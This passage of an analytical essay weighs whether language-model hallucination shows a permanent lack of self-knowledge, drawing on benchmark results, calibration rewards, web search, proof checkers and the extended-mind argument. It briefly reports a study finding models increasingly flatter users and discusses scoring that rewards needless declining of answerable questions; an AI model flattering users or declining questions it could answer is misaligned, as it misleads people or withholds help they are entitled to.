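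But a question left the persistent group if the model expressed uncertainty just once, even if it answered every other version confidently. A model that occasionally wrote "I don't know" at random would produce a similar shift. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often the same invitation made the models doubt correct answers.

The best evidence for the diagnosis comes from the remaining 4% of questions, where the models answered wrongly every time and never expressed doubt, even when invited to. Detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of these errors. Among such methods, those that read activity inside the network were the best at finding persistent errors, so some of these errors may be detectable there even when the text shows no sign of them. Still, a few firmly held misconceptions would produce the same pattern, and they don't show that models generally can't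 tell knowledge from guesswork.

### Knowledge without a source

Park (2026), in *Position*, defends the diagnosis with an argument about memory. Park counts keeping track of where one's knowledge came from as part of metacognition. A person may trust a date less after remembering that it came from a film. A language model's gradual training leaves no record of which text taught it what. Park compares this training to human implicit memory, which builds habits and skills through repetition. Explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus, can store a fact or an event after one exposure. Park considers hallucination an expected by-product of learning without explicit memory, and argues that AGI will need an artificial version of it.

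A record of sources might have prevented the mistake about Karpathy, because the model could have checked whether it had ever read a list of his papers instead of relying on how familiar his name was. Burnell and colleagues count knowing where information came from as part of metacognition, so current models would probably lose marks on metacognition for lacking such a record.

But people don't need to remember a source to know that they know something. Most adults can't say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, yet they are right to be certain of it. Park's own description of human memory includes semantic memory, a store of general facts that people can use without recalling how they learned them. Park also cites studies of patients with damage to the hippocampus who had impaired memory for events but intact general knowledge.

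Park replies that models don't have real semantic memory either, because they fail on some problems that require the same knowledge they apply successfully in closely related ones. The recoverable errors that Kim and colleagues found are examples of this. They show that models use their knowledge inconsistently, which is a weakness, but an inconsistent system could still notice when it was unsure.

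Park also explains why the theory is difficult to test. Failures count as evidence that a model lacks explicit memory, but later successes don't show that it has gained it, because developers may have added the failed problems to its training. Park suggests withholding all multiplication problems from training, then checking whether the model can multiply once it has learned addition and the definition of multiplication. This would be a good test of explicit memory, but not of metacognition. The models that Kadavath and Kumaran studied had no record of their sources but could still rank their answers by how likely they were to be right, though imperfectly. This suggests that this part of metacognition doesn't need such a record.

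### Epistemia and the news experiment

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues use "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. They asked six models to classify 2,286 news websites as reliable or unreliable and compared the results with expert ratings. The models recognised 85–97% of the unreliable sites, but two of them also misclassified about a third of the reliable ones.

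Google's Gemini scored 0.78 when given only a site's address and 0.86 when given the text of its homepage, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers take this small gap as a sign that models may rely on associations from training instead of assessing what is on the page. That is plausible, but a well-informed person can also judge a famous newspaper by its name, so relying on prior knowledge of a source does not show that a model cannot tell what it knows.

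Fifty people judged the reliability of Italian news sites using the same procedure as a team of Gemini-based programs. The people and the programs each chose five criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to the expert ratings. The programs identified all the unreliable sites but also rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable.

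Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus later cited this research for the claim that people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment where models gave confident verdicts. The published comparison can't establish this, because both people and programs had to finish by calling each site reliable or unreliable and couldn't withhold judgment. An experiment that offered both groups an "unsure" option would test the claim much better.

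The meaning of "epistemia" has also shifted. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe it as a structural condition that persists even when a model's answers are accurate and calibrated. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. If epistemia can occur with a model that is always right, hallucination is not evidence for it. People may well stop evaluating claims when they receive a finished, fluent answer, but that flaw in their judgment doesn't show whether a model can tell what it knows.

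The Scientific American article also argues that a model can't know when it is hallucinating, because it can't represent truth. Like Marcus's claim about truth and falsehood, this sets a higher standard than the requirement does, since a system could withhold its guesses without having any concept of truth. Critics may reply that such a system would only be simulating self-knowledge. They would then need to show that general intelligence requires actual self-knowledge, which they can't do by counting false answers.

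### When a signal counts as an ability

Suppose Anna presses harder with her pencil when she knows an answer, but has never noticed this. Her teacher could tell her guesses from the answers she knew by feeling the back of the page. Anna still couldn't, even though the information came from her. Similarly, finding a pattern inside a network that only researchers can read is not enough to refute the diagnosis.

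A useful test is to see what makes the model act on the signal. If an instruction or an option to abstain is enough, the model already has the ability and was not using it. If the model needs further training, it lacks the ability for now. Needing training would support the diagnosis for the current model but count against the permanence premise, because training would have supplied the missing ability.

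By this test, GPT-4o could tell what it knew to some extent, since it declined selectively as soon as it had the option. This is enough to reject the claim that language models have no metacognition, but not to show that GPT-4o met the requirement, because it gave up so many right answers and still got nearly a third of its attempts wrong. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, which followed the instruction about confidence only after the researchers found a suitable wording. It is weakest for the model that recognised Karpathy's name, at least on that question, because its signal was wrong and acting on it more faithfully would not have helped.

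## How far training has reduced hallucination

Developers have spent years training models to hallucinate less, so we can check the premise that hallucination is permanent against their results. The most detailed public results come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test launched in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

### Three scores from one test

The first version of the test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them so that they would be hard for leading models. In one question, the model has to give the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct,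 28.0 as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The model is told to give just the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

Artificial Analysis reports each model's accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100.

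Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard for December 2026, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model answers about 12 questions in every 100 wrongly. It declines another nine or gets them partly right. Its hallucination rate, the share of these 21 questions that it answers wrongly, is therefore about 57%.

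Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both have a hallucination rate of 4% on the same leaderboard. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion connections, is third with 8%. A model can decline to answer even if it is too small to store much expert knowledge.

The Gemini models' low hallucination rate comes with fewer right answers than Fable 5.2 gives. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, the Gemini models can therefore be right on at most about 66% of the questions, and they must decline or only partly answer at least about a third.

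In March 2026, a different model led each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 14 | 61% |
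| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14% | 21% | 65% | −8 | 25% |

(The leaderboard also gave two older Claude Opus models a hallucination rate of 0%. This looks like missing data, since one of them had a rate of 48% at launch.)

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but almost never declined one. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most of the questions and still gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model's accuracy is separate from its tendency to decline questions, and a low hallucination rate alone proves little. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored a net zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they first tested.

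A high hallucination rate doesn't prove poor self-knowledge either. A perfectly calibrated model with 60% confidence in every answer gets a higher net score by answering every question than by declining, and its hallucination rate is then 100%. AA-Omniscience measures whether a model answers or declines, and only indirectly how confident it is.

### From November 2025 to December 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025), only three models had a net score above zero. According to the announcement, all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy.

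| | Version | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | 1 | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 5 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| March 2026 | 1 | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 25% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| April 2026 | 1 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| September 2026 | 1 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
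| December 2026 | 1.1 | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, in October 2026 (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The new version drops questions that had become too easy to tell models apart, so most models score lower on it, and the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to a newer grading model in August, which changed most models' overall intelligence scores by less than a point.

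Much of the progress came from models answering more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard at launch, got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. A year later, Fable 5.2 got only 12% of a harder set wrong. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was 57%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers because it could answer more questions correctly, not because it declined a larger share of the rest. GPT-5.5 is a more extreme case. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 57%, but a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of only 20. That means it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 86%.

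Google's models improved in the other way. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 91%, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 50%, and the two Gemini 4 models had 4%, though those two were tested on the newer questions. Gemini 4 Carbon is capable as well as cautious. Martindale (2026) reports in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 in benchmarks.

Model size doesn't seem to explain such changes. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Extra reasoning has mixed effects. In the March results, Claude 4 Sonnet got 22% of answers right with or without reasoning, but reasoning cut its wrong answers from 32% to 22%. Going from no reasoning to the maximum amount raised GPT-5.2's correct answers from 29% to 44%, but also raised its hallucination rate from 61% to 80%.

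Invented references seem to have declined the most. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses have changed. The newest models hardly ever cited works that don't exist. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to flatter users.

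### Whether any model meets the 5% criterion

Hendrycks and colleagues set the limit at 5% on SimpleQA. The table below compares that limit with the GPT-5 results that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026.

AA-Omniscience has different questions, so newer models' results on it can't settle whether those models would pass. The results do give some idea of how close the models are.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5, SimpleQA | GPT-5 declining when two answers disagree, SimpleQA | Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience | Gemini 4 Argon, AA-Omniscience |
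|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 44% | 14% | 12% | 4% or less |
| Questions attempted | 47% | 25% | About 13% | Under 5% if it gets more than about 43% right |
| Questions not answered correctly | 86% | 24% | 57% | 4% |

Neither version of GPT-5 passes under any denominator, and Fable 5.2 would also fail if it behaved on SimpleQA as it does on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Argon would pass under two of the denominators and probably the third, partly by declining many questions, which the criterion allows.

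OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is also below 5%, but it comes from an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that around the model's launch in September 2026, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% and back. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup.

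Astra did better than Sol in both versions of the test, which is fairly clear evidence of improvement, but the size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its tests of the model, gives hardly any details of this test, not even the number of questions. Without the accuracy, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from declining to answer.

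### Rewarding doubt

Developers can discourage confident errors by giving a wrong answer a lower reward than "I don't know", like the exam marking that Kalai and colleagues propose. They can also have the model state its confidence with each answer and reward it for being accurate about that. One such reward gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. It then subtracts (*q* − *r*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *c*, the expected reward is

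*c* − *c*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *c*)*q*²

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *c*. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 points on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected score is *c*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

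Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT trained a model with this reward in 2025. It was much better calibrated than, and about as accurate as, a model rewarded only for right answers. Its calibration also improved on kinds of questions it had not trained on, though it remained much worse there than on familiar ones. Similarly, the predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia carried over only partly to new subjects.

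A model taught to decline questions will sometimes decline one it would have got right. The table compares this loss in four cases, per 100 questions. The last column shows how many right answers a model would lose for each wrong one avoided if it withheld answers at random.

| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Lost per wrong answer avoided | Same, if declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
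| GPT-4o, when given an option to abstain | 34 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, declining when two answers disagree | 7 | 30 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2 | 49 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 18 | 0.04 | 1.4 |

The first three rows use SimpleQA questions (multiple-choice ones for GPT-4o), and the fourth uses AA-Omniscience. GPT-4o's choices were only slightly better than chance, but on the 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1,067 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and only 39 fewer right ones.

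The last two rows compare different models, so the newer one may have learned facts that made up for some of the right answers it lost by declining. The scores also don't show what Google changed in training. Still, if Gemini had chosen at random which questions to decline, new knowledge would have had to make up for about 25 lost right answers in every 100 questions. That seems unlikely, since its total accuracy hardly changed.

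Scoring rules can also encourage too much caution. The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination (100% minus the rate) a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. But it would still have 12 wrong answers while its failures fell from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and its index score would fall by about 0.04 points. A developer who followed the index would have a small reason to prefer the less helpful model.

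Memorised answers can't explain the general improvement. Artificial Analysis has released some of its questions, so developers could have trained their models on the answers, but when it compared 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1, the scores were almost identical, and on average 0.2 points lower on the public ones. However, the private questions cover the same topics in the same format, and the model is always told that declining is better than being wrong. A model that declines to guess under those conditions might guess more often in ordinary conversation, where nobody has mentioned the option of declining.

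### Forecasts of an end to hallucination

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would take a year and a half or two years to greatly reduce the problem, and that people would then no longer be talking about it.

Both were too optimistic about the date. At the end of 2025, 33 of the 36 models in AA-Omniscience still did not give more right answers than wrong ones, even though the instructions gave them the option to decline. The test questions are much harder than most users' questions, so this result overstates how often people encountered hallucinations. But people were still talking about the problem in April 2026, when the false references in South Africa's AI policy came to light.

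The missed deadlines did not show that training had reached its limit. Within about a year of Gemini 3 Pro's release, Google had models that declined nearly every AA-Omniscience question they couldn't answer correctly. Suleyman's forecast seems to have come true late for invented references and for Gemini 4's closed-book answers. It still seems premature for Fable 5.2, which makes a false claim on more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

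### Hidden or supplied

The permanence premise is compatible with training that hides a missing ability, as Anna's teacher hid hers by having her skip all of chemistry. If Google had trained Gemini 3.1 Pro to decline whole subjects in this way, the model should have lost many more right answers than it did.

Critics could explain the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ways, and both are a problem for their argument. If training gave the newer model an ability that the older one lacked, their premise that the lack is permanent is false. If the older model already had the ability and training only taught the model to use it, critics were wrong to say that the older model lacked it. Fable 5.2's 57% rate is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because a well-calibrated model that answers whenever it is more than half sure could have the same rate.

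Critics can reply that Gemini may have learned a cruder rule, such as declining whenever a question looks obscure. On a test of expert questions, that rule might remove many wrong answers and few correct ones, even if the model couldn't distinguish facts it had learned from facts it hadn't. The worry is reasonable, because Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed at an answer about Karpathy's papers when only his name was familiar. Researchers could test it by asking Gemini 4 about minor works by famous people and major works by obscure ones. A model that relied on fame would guess about the minor works and decline questions about the major ones even when it had learned the answers, while a model that relied on what it had learned would decline only the questions it couldn't answer.

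## Whether search and checking count as the agent's own reliability

A model that declines to answer avoids a false statement but leaves the user without an answer. Search can supply one, and a separate checker can stop a false answer before it reaches the user. According to the permanence premise, these aids only hide a missing ability. To judge that claim, we need to know how well search and checking work, and whether an agent deserves credit for reliability it gets from a tool.

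### From question to answer

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test question about when in 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a drug "orphan" status, which is for treatments of rare diseases. The question identifies the drug only by its database number, DB11978. The answer is October.

A model that hasn't memorised the number has to find out which drug the number belongs to, then search for the decision. It writes search terms, and a program sends them to a search engine and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then chooses which results to rely on, reads them and writes an answer, and a false statement can enter at every step.

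| Step | What could go wrong with the drug question |
|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model gives a month from memory and never looks it up |
| Writing the query | It copies the number wrongly and finds another drug |
| Searching | The search engine returns only pages about the drug's status in the United States |
| Selecting | The model relies on a careless website that has the wrong month |
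| Reading | It mistakes the date of the application for the date of the decision |
| Answering | It finds the right month but adds a detail that no page contains |

Users can cause errors too. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 experiment in which researchers questioned six models with web search about BBC News reports, in six languages, every day for two weeks. According to the article, a correct answer is less likely when the question contains a mistaken name, or when the retrieved document lacks the necessary fact or is in a language the model reads poorly.

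Selecting sources is hard because the web contains deliberate falsehoods, such as the propaganda described in Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims from the internet both before and after the charity published articles about those claims. A correction helps only if the search finds it and the model uses it instead of the original claim.

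Models may also rely too much on what they are told. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested about a dozen models in controlled settings such as chess games and simple grid worlds. The leading models made almost no mistakes about what they could directly observe, but models consistently relied on claims they encountered in these settings over their own observations.

Still, a model can filter out falsehoods that a search engine passes on. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

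Errors in the last two steps are the hardest for users to notice, because the source is real and checking that it exists doesn't reveal them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly cited the paper introducing SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper requires questions whose answers don't change.

### What search achieves

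With web search, language models can answer almost all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and about 3% of the test's official answers may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 without search, and it got 49%.

A model with a search engine still has to decide whether it has found enough to answer. Cheng and colleagues wrote or selected 1,884 difficult questions that usually need several searches, and gave every model the same search engine. Gemini 3 Pro did best, answering 83.8% correctly and declining 4.4%, so it got about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 73.2% correctly and declined 16.9%, so it got about 10% wrong. The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, is 73% for Gemini and 37% for Claude.

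Long answers are even harder. Fan and colleagues asked models open-ended questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions, and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. A program fetched the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed this check. For programming, it instead gives the percentage of answers that contained an invented package or function.

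| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These figures overstate how often the models said something false, because a true claim also fails if the cited source doesn't support it. On the research questions, search cut wrong or non-existent references from 38.6% to 7.0% of Claude's claims and from 28.1% to 6.4% of GPT-5.2's, but claims that the source did not support remained common, at 29.5% for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. This is partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, and GPT-5.2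 cited research papers more often than Claude did.

Mistakes also spread within a conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later.

Both of those models date from late 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations chosen because users had complained of errors in them.

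### From legal research to legal work

Companies that sell legal research tools once advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested leading products of 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. This was an important correction to the advertising, but it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

The best recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which sets AI agents 120 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. The tasks, designed by the legal AI company Harvey, require the agent to find what it needs in a closed set of client documents. One sample task is to review the contracts of a company up for sale and report which ones a change of ownership would affect. Three AI models judge the result against a detailed list of criteria.

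Work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination (one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point), even if it meets every criterion. After this penalty, the score is the average share of judges who find that the work meets all the criteria.

| | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
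| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

(All four ran at their maximum setting.)

Hallucination explains very little of why the top score was only 20.8%. Astra for Law, which earned that score, produced about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks, so the penalty can have made it fail only about 3% of them. On the other tasks it failed, it missed at least one criterion. The penalty mattered far more for Muse Spark, which met more of the criteria than any other leading system but averaged more than one material hallucination per task.

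Remembering facts and reporting documents faithfully seem to be partly separate skills, so doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at the other. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's closed-book test, but it hallucinated about 12 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on legal documents. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 percentage points on closed-book questions but was five points worse at keeping to a given document.

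### When a checker can catch the error

A system can also become reliable by having a model propose answers and a separate process reject the bad ones. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports a recent example, in which OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to find values that satisfy every condition. According to the hypothesis, for some fixed number *c* above 1, every method needs at least about *c*ⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* variables. OpenAI's refutation proves that no such number exists. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026),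 which gives a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than *c*ⁿ for every *c* above 1. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A small program at its core checks that each line of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by fixed rules. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A language model may produce many failed attempts, but Lean rejects them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is usually much easier than checking the proof.

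A checker this strict can make even a very poor guesser reliable. If one proposed proof in 1,000 is right, the system needs about 1,000 attempts on average, but any proof it accepts is correct. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is much less useful, especially when most proposals are wrong. The table assumes the checker accepts every right answer.

| Proposals that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong, with a perfect checker | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the checker passes 5% of wrong proposals |
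|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 98% |

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean. Running code will reveal that a function doesn't exist, but not whether the program does what the customer wanted. Checking a claim about history or medicine means finding and reading sources, which brings back all the problems of retrieval. Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check some 120 claims for Fan and colleagues. In 92.5% of cases they agreed on whether the source supported the claim, and the automatic checker agreed with them in 87.9%.

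A second language model is a cheap checker, but it may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text, in which case consulting it adds little. Some questions, such as what a dead politician privately intended, may also have no surviving evidence for any checker to use.

### The charge of contortion

With search, GPT-5-thinking gets at most 4.9% of SimpleQA questions wrong, whether the examiner counts all questions or only those attempted. That is just inside the 5% limit in *A Definition of AGI*, but the result would not count because the paper requires examiners to switch search off.

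"A Definition of AGI" describes search as a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness elsewhere and so creates a brittle illusion of generality. The paper argues that search hides two faults in a model's memory. The model can't reliably retrieve facts it has already stored, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of private conversations and changing circumstances.

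There is good evidence that language models recall facts poorly. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that leading models have stored nearly all facts but struggle to recall many of them. Search often retrieves a fact the model had already stored, much as people look up a name that is on the tip of their tongue. An examiner measuring recall is right to switch search off, just as Anna's teacher takes away the textbook before a quiz. That doesn't mean a general intelligence has to recall facts unaided.

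The lack of a lasting memory is a serious gap, but Hendrycks and colleagues already score it separately, and GPT-5 got zero for it. So it gives them no further reason to discount a fact that a model looked up correctly. They also suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that continually adjusts the model's connections. Since they don't object to all additions, they need to explain why such a module could count as memory when a searchable store of text does not.

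### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that the boundary between the head and the outside world has no special importance. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say we should call this process thinking, because we would if it happened inside the head.

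Their best-known case extends the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her.

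Clark and Chalmers do not think that every resource a person can access is part of the mind. Otto rarely acts without his notebook, can consult it easily and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also wrote each entry because he had accepted it as true, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure that belief requires this. They expected that, for most people, the internet would fail to meet several of these conditions.

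Web search is a poor match for Otto's notebook in a model's case too. Models answer many questions without searching, can't open some of the pages they find, and have not previously accepted what those pages contain. A worse problem is that Otto accepts his notebook's contents automatically. This is safe for him because he wrote the notebook himself, but a model that accepted every page it found would repeat propaganda, so resembling Otto more in this respect would make it less reliable. A file of notes that the model had checked and saved would be a much better match.

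Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, and they say he falsely believes it is there. By the same reasoning, if a system gets credit for the true entries in its store, the false entries must also count against it.

Some opponents object that Otto has to look at his notebook, while Inga remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto's mind, which is the point in dispute. Gertler, a philosopher who discusses the argument critically, finds the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim that a calculator someone always carries can be part of their cognitive processing. A defender of search needs only the claim about processing, and can count searching the web as part of how a model thinks without saying that the model believes everything on it.

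A more troubling objection is that Otto's brain, not the notebook, decides when to look up the address and what to do with it. This doesn't show that the notebook lies outside his mind, since Inga's memory doesn't make those decisions for her either. But it does suggest looking for the agent's own contribution in the part that makes them.

People's reliance on one another supports the same conclusion. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and depended on his wife, Nell, to recognise people at tournaments. Doctors look up doses and scholars use libraries, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. But we would worry about a doctor who could not tell which doses she needed to look up.

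### Knowing when to look something up

This suggests that reliability from a tool counts as the agent's own if the agent can tell when it needs the tool. This criterion fits the requirement, since someone who knows when to look things up can tell what they know from what merely seems plausible. It also explains what is right about the permanence premise. If a developer's program runs a search before every answer, the answers may improve a great deal without the model getting any better at detecting the limits of its memory, whereas a model that searches because it is unsure is using its own knowledge of those limits.

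Otto is only an apparent counterexample. He consults his notebook about nearly everything because his memory is poor, which makes always checking a sensible policy. A program that forces a model to search every time produces the same behaviour without any such judgment. We can tell the two cases apart by taking the tool away. Without his notebook, Otto should admit that he doesn't know the way to the museum, and a model that can't search should likewise admit that it couldn't look up the answer.

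OpenAI ran a test much like this. It gave models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the models failed to mention this in their final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging, but it is easier for a model to admit that a tool is broken than to recognise which facts it needs the tool for.

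A harder test would limit how often the tool can be used. Suppose Anna, who knows six of her ten answers, may look up any four. If she can tell which answers she doesn't know, she looks those up and gets all ten right. If she picks four questions at random, she can expect about 8.2, counting lucky guesses. The gap between those scores measures her self-knowledge, even though the textbook supplies the answers.

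The search test by Cheng and colleagues can't measure whether a model searches only when it needs to, because they chose questions that were likely to need a search. Frequent searching doesn't show good judgment either. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and got the most right, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and got only 67.3% right. A better test would mix those questions with ones the model can answer without searching, and deduct points for every search.

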